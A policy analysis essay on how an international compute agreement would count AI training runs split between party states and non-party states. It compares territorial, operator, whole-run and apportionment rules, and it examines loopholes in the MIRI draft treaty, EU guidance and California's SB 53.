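# AI training runs that place part of their compute in states outside a compute agreement

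## What would a compute agreement limit, and how can part of a training run fall outside it?

A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits how much computation developers may use to train AI models. So far such agreements exist only as proposals. One detailed draft, from 2025, starts with the United States and China, the two states that lead in AI, and depends on the other states joining later. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and computers in different countries can work on the same task. A state that has accepted a limit could therefore direct a training run and place some of the computers in a state that has not joined. Whether this breaks the agreement depends on what exactly the agreement limits.

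### Training compute

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values and repeats a cycle, called a step, many times. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and the software measures the errors and works out which way each parameter should move to reduce them. This list of corrections is called the gradient. The software then uses it to move all the parameters a little.

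The arithmetic in each step consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A run's training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. By this rule, training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

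AI models are trained on specialised chips. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA, which performs very roughly 10^15 useful operations per second in training. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time, so a thousand chips running for a hundred days provide the same total as ten thousand running for ten days. The location of the chips does not affect the total.

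A compute agreement limits training compute, even though people worry about the finished model, mostly because compute can be checked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. It argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Unlike software, the chips also come through a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, NVIDIA designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

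Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Algorithms and data improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model and a fixed threshold becomes more permissive. For this reason, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into algorithms and lets the parties revise the thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says only that the size of a pre-training run (the first and usually largest phase of training) is sometimes a proxy for risk. It adds that a future agreement may need to consider later phases of training, or the compute that models use after deployment.

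### Limits on runs and limits on clusters

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and be monitored by inspectors, while smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's summary also gives a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the phase in which a developer refines a model after its main training.

These limits are low compared with the training runs companies already do. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and MIRI counts about thirty above that mark by 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would both have been illegal to train. Scher and colleagues defend the low limits by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting a limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

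The draft sets the threshold for a cluster, a group of chips that work together, at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Any larger concentration of chips is allowed only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

The cluster limit backs up the run limit only as long as small clusters work alone. At 10^15 operations per second each, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A cluster small enough to stay out of the monitored facilities is therefore too slow to break the strict limit on its own in any useful time. A hundred such clusters working on the same model would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if coordinating them caused no slowdown.

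Instead of capping each run, an agreement could give every state a national budget, a cap on all the training FLOP it uses in a given period. Either way, the parties have to add up FLOP, so they must agree on whose FLOP to count.

Clusters are easy enough to inspect, because each has an address and an inspector can walk through the building and count the chips. A training run is harder to inspect because it is a sum of operations spread over weeks and many machines, connected only by their use in training one model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden run. This can work well for data centres that inspectors know about and may enter, but the register doesn't include hours on chips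 anywhere else.

### One run at several sites

Developers have good reason to keep all the chips of a run close together, because in ordinary training the chips must combine their gradients after every step. For a model of ten billion parameters, at two bytes per number, one set of gradients is 20 gigabytes, and steps are only seconds apart. Cables inside a data centre can move that much data in time, but an ordinary connection between two countries is too slow.

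A developer can reduce traffic between sites by synchronising them rarely. Each site, or node, holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for, say, a hundred steps on its own share of the data. It then sends out only the net change in its parameters. The nodes average their changes and continue training from the result. This cuts traffic between sites about a hundredfold, and compressing the changes cuts it further. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the developer has to choose an interval short enough for the average still to be a good model. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023.

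Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, used a version of it in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a language model of ten billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to fourteen nodes of eight H100s each worked at once, on three continents. By the rule of thumb above, the run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have required approval under the MIRI draft. Yet each node had only half the number of chips at which the cluster limit begins. The run used less than a tenth of the compute at which the draft would forbid training outright, and a run a hundred times larger would be harder to coordinate. But it shows that machines on different continents, joined by ordinary network connections, can train a single model.

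Scher and Thiergart had already taken this into account in their advice on verification. They recommend tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres, partly because distributed training "will allow many data centers to effectively act as one". They also expect that, without an agreement, developers will do their large runs in a few large data centres because that is cheapest. Once an agreement forbids such runs, cheaters will have a reason to spread the work across sites to hide it. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could join others in a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. The MIRI draft lists distributed training among the fields of research that the parties would restrict, though by then the basic method will have been public for years.

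### The scenario

Suppose a compute agreement is in force and a training run involves two states. The directing state is a party to the agreement, and its government or a company under its jurisdiction decides on the run, writes the code, chooses the data and will own the model. The host state, which never joined, has a data centre, electricity and a network connection. It has no duty to register chips, report training or admit inspectors.

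The developer places a copy of the starting model at a node in each state. Both nodes train their copies, periodically exchange the changes, and end up with the same finished model. The run's total compute is above the ceiling, but the part used in the directing state's territory is below it.

Inspectors may enter only the first site. There they find a registered cluster with the right number of chips, and logs of a training job that stays under the limit. If they look at the network, they may notice bursts of data going abroad and coming back at regular intervals. They can ask what the data is, but they cannot inspect the machines abroad, and the government there has no obligation to answer them.

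The cluster limit does not apply to the host state's chips, because that state never agreed to it. The run limit might still bind the directing state, which did agree, but only if the agreement counts computation abroad towards the total and somebody can establish how much there was. The directing state can truthfully report everything it did at home and maintain that the agreement does not cover the rest.

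The developer may own the foreign chips or rent them from a local operator who doesn't know what the job is. The host government may be a partner in the project or may not ask about it. A company may also have placed the compute abroad without its own government's knowledge.

A party to the agreement would need only one country outside it with spare electricity to host part of a training run, since the party would supply the engineers, the code and perhaps the chips. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, with sanctions available for the reluctant, and they may be right. They also argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the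 next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are for outsiders that build frontier models themselves, and hosting part of another country's run requires much less.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced would cap training compute. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, a term the White House did not define. The American account calls it a "super intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's current term for AI. Beijing's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the president's science adviser,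 Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A compute agreement with international inspectors would be a clear case of what he was warning against.

The November meeting in Shenzhen did not change this. Beforehand, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and have the two sides alert each other to serious incidents. Afterwards he reported that the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Xi and President Biden reached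 a similar understanding in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting in one year, according to The Korea Times's *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between the US government and six companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls within each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of them limits how much compute a company may use. The European Union's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers whose training runs reach 10^25 FLOP, but it allows them to train above that threshold.

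The closest current parallel to this scenario comes from export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in the data centres of third countries. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power abroad on chips they could not buy at home. The United States wrote these rules alone, and China has not promised anyone a limit on compute that it could be accused of evading. But a developer in one state was already using machines in another, and the government that objected had to act through the supply of chips.

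## How much of the run is charged under each counting rule?

Whether the state directing a run has broken the agreement depends on how many FLOP it is charged under the counting rule. Under a territorial rule, a state is charged only for computation on its own territory. Under an operator rule, it is charged for computation anywhere by its government bodies and by companies under its jurisdiction. Under a whole-run rule, the state that directs a run is charged for all of it, wherever it takes place. Under an apportionment rule, a run's FLOP are divided among several states by location, funding or ownership.

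### One run, counted four ways

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out an official method for estimating training compute. The method multiplies the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieve. The worked example for the H100 uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a share of 50%. The share is well below 100% because chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other.

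Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100-equivalents for 35 days, or 3,024,000 seconds:

1,000 × 3,024,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Each chip contributes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If 600 of the chips are in the directing state and 400 are in a non-party, the home part of the run is 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the foreign part is 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

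The table gives the directing state's account in units of 10^24 FLOP, so anything above 1.0 is a breach. The developer runs the foreign machines itself in the first two cases, and a subsidiary founded in the host state runs them in the third.

| Rule | 600 chips at home, 400 abroad | 50 at home, 950 abroad | 600 at home, 400 abroad under a local subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.9 |
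| Operator | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 or 1.5 |
| Whole-run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Apportionment by place | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| Apportionment by funding, developer pays 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The Commission accepts estimates of these figures with an error of up to 30%. With that margin, the whole run is between 1.05 and 1.95, which is entirely above the ceiling. The home part is between 0.63 and 1.17, so under the territorial rule the run could be above or below the ceiling. An agreement with a hard ceiling would have to specify which end of the range counts.

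The Commission also accepts a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. For a model of 25 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens, this gives the same total of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule gives only the total for the run, whereas the chip-based method adds up the compute used at each site. Any rule that splits a run between countries therefore needs records from each site.

### Territory

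Compute is easiest to count by territory. Each chip is in one place, so the totals of different states never overlap. This rule also matches what governments control, since a state can inspect a data centre in its territory or order it to shut down.

The ceiling is just as easy to avoid under this rule. A 35-day run stays below it with up to 668 chips at home, however many are abroad. Whether the developer put 400 or 4,000 chips in the non-party, the directing state would still report 0.9 × 10^24. With 50 chips at home, the domestic part is 7.5 × 10^22, which would need approval under MIRI's thresholds but would pass as a modest run. With six, it drops below 10^22 and needs no approval.

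*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares a run's compute to the distance a car has travelled. By that comparison, the territorial rule counts only the kilometres driven on home roads. The rule also gives developers a reason to move their machines to countries where inspectors can't go, which may leave the other parties knowing less about large training runs than they did before the agreement.

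### The operator

The operator rule counts compute that the developer operates abroad. If the developer owns the 400 foreign machines and its own staff run them, the directing state is charged with 1.5 × 10^24 and is in breach. Governments are familiar with this idea because they already regulate what their companies do abroad in many fields.

It can be hard to decide who the operator is, because developers often rent their computing power. Suppose a company of the host state owns the 400 chips and the developer only submits the job. If the operator is whoever owns and runs the hardware, the foreign part of the run belongs to a company of the non-party, and the directing state is again charged only 0.9 × 10^24. If the operator is whoever orders the computation, the directing state is charged the full 1.5 × 10^24. The hardware definition also produces odd charges. If a cloud company from one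 party rents machines to a foreign developer, that developer's run is charged to the company's home state, although nobody in that state decided anything about the model.

The same difficulty arises if the developer founds a subsidiary under the host state's law to run the 400 chips. A treaty that assigns companies by place of incorporation would charge the directing state with 0.9 × 10^24, while one that assigns them by control would charge it with 1.5 × 10^24. California's frontier AI law has wording for control that a treaty could use. The copy in the AGORA legislation database, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. If the operator rule included a similar definition, the developer would gain nothing by founding a subsidiary, but an independent firm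 doing the same work under contract would still fall outside the definition.

### The whole run

The whole-run rule gives 1.5 × 10^24 in all three cases, because the count doesn't depend on where the machines are or who owns them. This fits the purpose of a ceiling, since the 600 chips at home and the 400 abroad train a single model whose final parameters benefit from all the computation. Moving chips across a border doesn't make that model smaller or safer, so it seems right that the count stays the same.

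The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to establish who directs the run and how much computation took place in a country that admits no inspectors. A government may also be held responsible for a project that one of its companies ran abroad without telling it. A strict version of the rule would allow this, on the theory that the government will then watch its companies more closely. Under a milder version, responsibility would depend on whether the government took reasonable steps, which would leave more room for governments that prefer not to know.

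The whole-run rule leaves a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer in a non-party directs the run and 700 of the 1,000 chips are in a party. The rule charges the whole run to the non-party, which never accepted a limit, and charges nothing to the party that housed more than 10^24 FLOP of training. A territorial rule would charge that party for the compute it housed. An agreement could apply both rules and hold each party to the larger figure.

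### Shares

Apportionment by place charges the directing state the same amount as the territorial rule. The remaining 0.6 × 10^24 is assigned to a state that has no limit, so that compute does not count under the agreement.

Under apportionment by funding, the location of the compute doesn't matter, but the directing state can avoid a breach if a partner funds enough of the run. If the developer pays 80% of the cost, the directing state is charged with 1.2 × 10^24 and is in breach. If a partner in the host state pays 40%, the charge falls to 0.9 × 10^24, which is within the limit. Any partner share above about a third is enough to avoid a breach. The partner could contribute cheap electricity, land or a loan that nobody expects the developer to repay, and inspectors would have to examine the project's finances to work out the true share.

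Counting by ownership is worse still, because two owners with half the rights each can both hold a full copy of the model and use all of its capabilities.

The more basic objection is that apportionment doesn't suit a per-run ceiling. A run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling, would be lawful for every participant if eleven states split it equally. The ceiling exists because of what a single model may be able to do, and splitting the compute among states doesn't make the model less capable. Apportionment makes more sense where the agreement limits total compute across projects, as a national budget does.

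### When two parties direct the run together

Suppose two parties, A and B, direct the run jointly, with 300 chips in each and 400 in the non-party. Under the territorial rule, A and B each report 0.45 × 10^24, less than half the ceiling, even though the whole run is 1.5 times the ceiling. Under the whole-run rule, each is charged the full 1.5 × 10^24, so both are in breach.

Charging a joint run in full to both A and B causes no double-counting problem under a per-run ceiling, because the ceiling applies to each run separately and no one adds A's figure to B's. A joint run of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP is lawful for both parties, and one of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP is unlawful for both, just as if either had done it alone.

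Under a national budget, by contrast, charging both parties in full for a joint run counts its compute twice. If A and B each have a budget of 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year, the joint run leaves each with 3.5 × 10^24. Together they are charged for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, although the chips performed only 1.5 × 10^24. The error is on the cautious side, but a joint project uses twice as much of its members' combined budget as a solo one of the same size, which penalises cooperation that the agreement is presumably meant to encourage. The same double counting occurs if a budget combines the whole-run rule with the territorial one, because machines in B that work on A's run would then appear on both accounts.

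For a budget, the parties that direct the run have to divide all of it among themselves, for example 0.75 × 10^24 FLOP each for A and B. If the non-party is given a share for the 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP done there, that compute again goes uncharged.

### What makes the pieces one run

So far the 600 chips and the 400 have been working on one run. A developer could arrange the work in several ways to make it look like two runs, so an agreement needs a test that would still identify it as one. The most promising test is whether all the computation contributes to the same parameters.

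Besides averaging copies at regular intervals, as described earlier, the developer could train in stages, at home for 35 days on 600 chips and then abroad for another 35 days on 400. Or it could train two models separately and merge their parameters once, at the end. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.5 × 10^24 in each case, because a developer that merges or averages the parameters of several models, or starts from existing parameters, should add in the compute that trained them.

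Merging at the end is still awkward because the developer has two lawful runs until the merge, which takes almost no computation itself. The breach therefore comes after nearly all the computation is done. Both laws considered here can apply before a model crosses the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross it, which can be before training begins. California's law covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. But intentions are hard to prove, and a developer could claim to have thought of the merge later.

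The count also depends on who does the later work. Under the guidelines, anything the original developer does after the first large run, or that others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. An independent outsider who modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. In the staged version of the example, the foreign part is two thirds of the home part, well over that threshold. But if the outsider adds only 0.25 × 10^24, the total rises to 1.15 × 10^24 and neither the developer nor the outsider is clearly responsible for all of it. A compute agreement should not copy this exception without changes. The Commission decides case by case whether the outsider is really independent, and treats control over the model's parameters as an important factor. That could also be a good test for identifying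 the directing state.

The European count leaves out some computation that benefits the model. The most important case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer counts the computation that produced the outputs, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the computation that trained the teacher. Suppose the teacher trains on 5,000 chips in the non-party for 35 days, using 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a smaller model then learns from it at home within the ceiling. Under the whole-run rule, the teacher's training is a separate run and a breach by itself, so leaving it out of the smaller model's count matters little. Under the territorial rule, neither run is a breach.

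Counting all the compute that went into a model's parameters can also be too strict. The training compute of DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are public, is already well above the ceiling. If an agreement counted that compute against everyone who builds on the model, a university adapting it would exceed the ceiling as soon as it began training. MIRI's separate limit on post-training seems better suited to such cases.

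### How European and Californian law count

California's SB 53, like the EU's AI Act, uses compute to decide which developers have extra duties, not to limit compute itself. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The example run is below both thresholds. If it were ten times larger, the home part would be 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the European threshold, and the whole run would be 1.5 × 10^25, above it.

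The European rule counts the whole run. The Commission says developers should generally account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including data generation and fine-tuning. The formula has no term for the country where the chips are located. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. If several organisations build a model for a consortium, the Commission will usually treat the coordinator, rather than every member, as the responsible provider.

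SB 53's definitions also contain nothing about location. They add together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A run a hundred times the size of the example would count as 1.5 × 10^26 operations, although only 0.9 × 10^26 took place at home. Splitting the run between companies might avoid the law even though splitting it between countries does not, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and includes affiliates only when adding up revenue. On a literal reading, two companies that each supplied half of that run would together have built a frontier model, but neither would be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading.

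The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 don't appear to have changed the compute threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes such as new deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on some kinds of generated imagery, but nothing on training compute. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

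Both laws therefore come close to a whole-run rule, except that they charge a company instead of the directing state. They are weak precedents for charging a state, since a government that agrees to regulate its companies hasn't agreed to answer for them to other governments. Overcounting also has milder consequences under these laws. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Overcounting in such a filter means a developer has to write some extra reports, whereas in a compute agreement it puts a state in breach of a treaty.

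## Do the draft agreements reach machines in non-party states?

The MIRI draft has no explicit counting rule, and its articles imply different ones. The article on training forbids the whole example run, including the part on the 400 foreign chips. The articles on registering chips and inspecting sites apply only in states that have joined. A directing state could therefore break the agreement with a run that nobody has the right to inspect in full.

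### The ban on training runs

Under Article IV, a party promises that its own training runs will stay within the limits and that it will not permit a larger run by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Neither the promises nor the definition mentions where the machines are. The 600 chips at home and the 400 abroad optimise the same parameters, so they perform a single run, which is above the ceiling. If a government agency conducts that run, the government has broken its promise not to conduct such runs.

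If a company conducts the training run, whether the agreement covers it depends partly on the word "permit", because a government that did not know about the run could argue that it had not permitted it. Article I is stricter and requires parties to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article II treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so under these two articles ignorance of the run is a weak excuse.

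The reporting duty also covers the whole run. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the party must hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A truthful report of the example run would therefore reveal a breach. If the directing state reported only the 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP done at home, its report would be false, though under a purely territorial rule it could claim that the same report was complete.

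The draft is less clear about cross-border runs below the ceiling. Suppose a developer uses 300 chips at home and 200 in a non-party for 35 days, or about 0.75 × 10^24 FLOP. The run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility", but the wording refers to a single facility. If inspectors must be present at every site, a host state can prevent approval by turning them away. If they need only be present at the home site, they could approve a run after seeing 60% of its chips. The first reading fits the draft's purpose better, and the inspectors could insist on it because either government may withhold approval or require changes.

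A developer could also use the two sites in turn, as in the staged version of the example. If the second stage, abroad, belongs to the same pre-training run, the run's total exceeds the ceiling. If it counts as post-training, its 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP are six times the separate post-training limit. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that they meant this limit for models that existed before the agreement. The developer could therefore argue that the limit does not apply, but the text covers any training after pre-training.

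Merging two finished models is a bigger problem, because the draft has no counterpart to the European rule on merged models. Each model alone stays under the ceiling, and averaging their parameters once isn't obviously a training run, since it involves no search or learning. The directing state would therefore have a reasonable defence.

### Registration and inspection

Under Article V, each party must ensure that all covered chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the draft would create. A covered cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents. Its chips can be in different buildings, because the definition also includes chips connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second and chips "networked to perform workloads together". According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an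 AI pause* (2026), the institute added a memory limit to the definition because of a study of dispersed training.

The phrase about workloads matters most for the example run. Sites in two countries that synchronise rarely can use a link well below 25 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, a model of 25 billion parameters (50 gigabytes) crosses the border in under seven minutes. But the two sites work on the same job, so under the definition they form one cluster of 1,000 chips.

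The directing state's duties are less clear when a cluster straddles its border. It clearly has to declare the 600 chips at home. On a strict reading, it has also broken Article V if the cluster has 400 chips in an undeclared building abroad, because the cluster is then not in a declared facility. That reading is possible but strained, because the rest of the article describes a domestic process in which the party finds its clusters within 120 days, moves them into declared facilities and updates a register at least every 90 days. A government can't do this in a country where it has no authority, and the host state has not promised to do it instead.

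The register may still show a link to the foreign part of a training run, because it must list the "associated interconnects" of the chips in each cluster. If the parties read this to include network links to other sites, the directing state would have to declare the link abroad or file a false register. The state could not avoid this question by keeping only a few chips at home, because sixteen or fewer may stay outside declared facilities only if nobody networks them into a larger cluster or uses them for prohibited training.

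If the developer ships chips from home to the host state, the party must give 14 days' notice and obtain approval for the transfer, and Article VI sets a presumption of refusal when the destination is a non-party. These requirements don't apply to chips that were already in the host state or that came from a supplier outside the agreement.

Inspections on demand are more clearly limited to sites in party states. Article X provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, and "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. A non-party has no such duty. The accompanying rules also assume that the site is in a party state, since the inspected party helps approve the team and the limit of twenty inspections a year applies to a party's territory. Scher and colleagues took the mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the clause they quote from it is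 broader than theirs because it also covers places outside a party's territory that are under its "jurisdiction or control".

The challenge inspection procedure could fail even inside party states. An inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If either directs the run, it can veto an inspection of its own suspected site. These two states are the most able to direct a very large run, so for now the veto may be a more serious weakness than the problem of machines in non-party states. The weakness is limited because inspectors work continuously at declared clusters without needing a vote, and both governments would also run their own verification programmes.

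Other parties can still question the directing state about machines abroad, because the duty to answer falls on the state. Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern, and the state in question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council may also ask a non-party for information but can't demand an answer. Whistleblower protections, including asylum, extend to contractors and suppliers with material information. A technician at the foreign site could use them if able to leave the country.

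A host state could accept inspectors without joining the agreement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip industry. However, Taiwan has strong reasons to cooperate with the United States, while a country that attracts AI business because it has no inspectors would lose its main attraction by admitting them.

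In the notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could place key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. This is meant to discourage withdrawal, but it would also make foreign machines much more common. The idea is not in the draft, and it would be safe only if the third countries were parties themselves or had agreed to inspections.

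### The research article goes further

Article VIII covers research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its fourth paragraph forbids parties to assist prohibited research, for example by funding, procuring, hosting or supervising it, or by providing controlled chips. Scher and colleagues say they wanted to hold each state responsible when a project crosses borders, such as when a company in one jurisdiction hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third.

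This case is close to the example run. If the third state is a non-party, it breaks no promise by hosting the work, but the first state must still answer for funding and supervising it. The paragraph applies only to research that the inspectorate has classified as prohibited. If it applied to training runs, it would settle most of the difficulty. A developer can place part of a run abroad without doing any prohibited research, by using published methods and an ordinary model design.

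Article VIII lists some training methods as restricted research, including decentralised methods that would allow dangerous development outside monitored facilities and any method "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits. This would cover a developer that invented a new way to hide a split run, but might not cover one that used an existing method. The obvious fix is to copy the list of verbs from Article VIII into Article IV.

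### What "jurisdiction" covers

The draft uses "jurisdiction" throughout but never defines it. Lawyers use the word for a state's power over its territory, and also for its power over its citizens and companies wherever they are. Article I places "borders" beside "jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction means more than territory. But the same article mentions development "within non-Party states and jurisdictions", where the word seems to mean a place. Article IV applies the word to entities and Article V to chips.

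A developer might found a subsidiary under the host state's law to run the 400 chips. If the parent company writes the code, starts the job and receives the model, the parent conducts the run and is plainly within the directing state's jurisdiction, so the subsidiary changes nothing. A careful developer would let the subsidiary employ the engineers, sign the contracts and own the model, which the parent would then license. On paper, a foreign company would then conduct the run. Whether that company is within the directing state's jurisdiction depends on whether the parent's control counts, and the draft has no test for control. Article IV does not stop the parent from using the model afterwards.

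The two uses of the word lead to different results when the developer rents chips from a cloud company in the host state. Article IV covers the run because the developer still conducts it in the ordinary sense, but Article V does not apply because the chips belong to a foreign company on foreign soil. Scher and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which a customer in a non-party rents chips inside a party, and they rely on inspectors at the data centre to catch a forbidden run. There are no such inspectors when a customer in a party rents chips in a non-party.

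A "data embassy" is a data centre in one country that operates under the jurisdiction of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Saudi Arabia wants to offer such sites on a much larger scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains that a guest country alone would operate the first kind. These centres would host a foreign entity's infrastructure and services as well as stored data, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

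The law was still a draft under review when last reported, in Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (June 2026). Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* (December 2025) had given early 2026 as the expected date for the final text.

If Saudi Arabia passes the law but stays outside a compute agreement, and the directing state opens a data embassy there, Saudi law would place the 400 chips within the directing state's jurisdiction. Article V would then require that state to declare the chips and open the site to inspectors, so the agreement would formally cover them. The directing state might not be able to meet this obligation alone, because inspectors need Saudi visas and Article X relies on the nation where the site is. A government that wanted to keep its chips out of the count would do better to rent ordinary servers.

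The opposite case, in which Saudi Arabia joined and a non-party opened a hub there, is worse because the chips would be in a party's territory but under the law of a state that had accepted no limits. Article V might not cover them, since it refers to jurisdiction but not borders.

The Saudi draft also provides for "virtual hubs", which TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law* describes as approved providers that host foreign AI systems under the jurisdiction of the customer's home country. This is rented capacity with a different legal label. If a treaty leaves "jurisdiction" undefined, the commercial law of a host state that never joined could decide whether a cluster needs to be registered.

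### Other drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets the same ceiling and also leaves "jurisdiction" undefined, but it is more lenient on runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer's state reports the run to a new international agency, and the run may start if the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days. Inspectors needn't be on site, so a run of 0.75 × 10^24 FLOP split across a border could go ahead without an inspection of either half.

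The earlier version is stronger in one respect. A majority of its 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, so a directing state on the council couldn't block one alone. The current version drops that rule for an arrangement that the United States and China might accept.

A 2023 treaty text, written as a template for a global compute cap, also starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but it limits models instead of runs. Each party would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the threshold. This is an advantage over Article IV, because a company that trained such a model through a foreign subsidiary could not lawfully bring it home, whoever had formally conducted the run.

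A ban on possessing such models could not be enforced against everyone who already has a copy. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the parameters of many of them. The ban would need a starting date and would apply only to models trained after it.

The 2023 text is also vague about verification. Parties must report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the text doesn't specify whether this includes chips that their companies own or rent abroad. It leaves access for outside investigators to later negotiations and mentions it only within the parties' own borders. It defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the misconduct takes place or to a trusted international agency. At a site in a non-party state, the first option would mean telling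 the host government.

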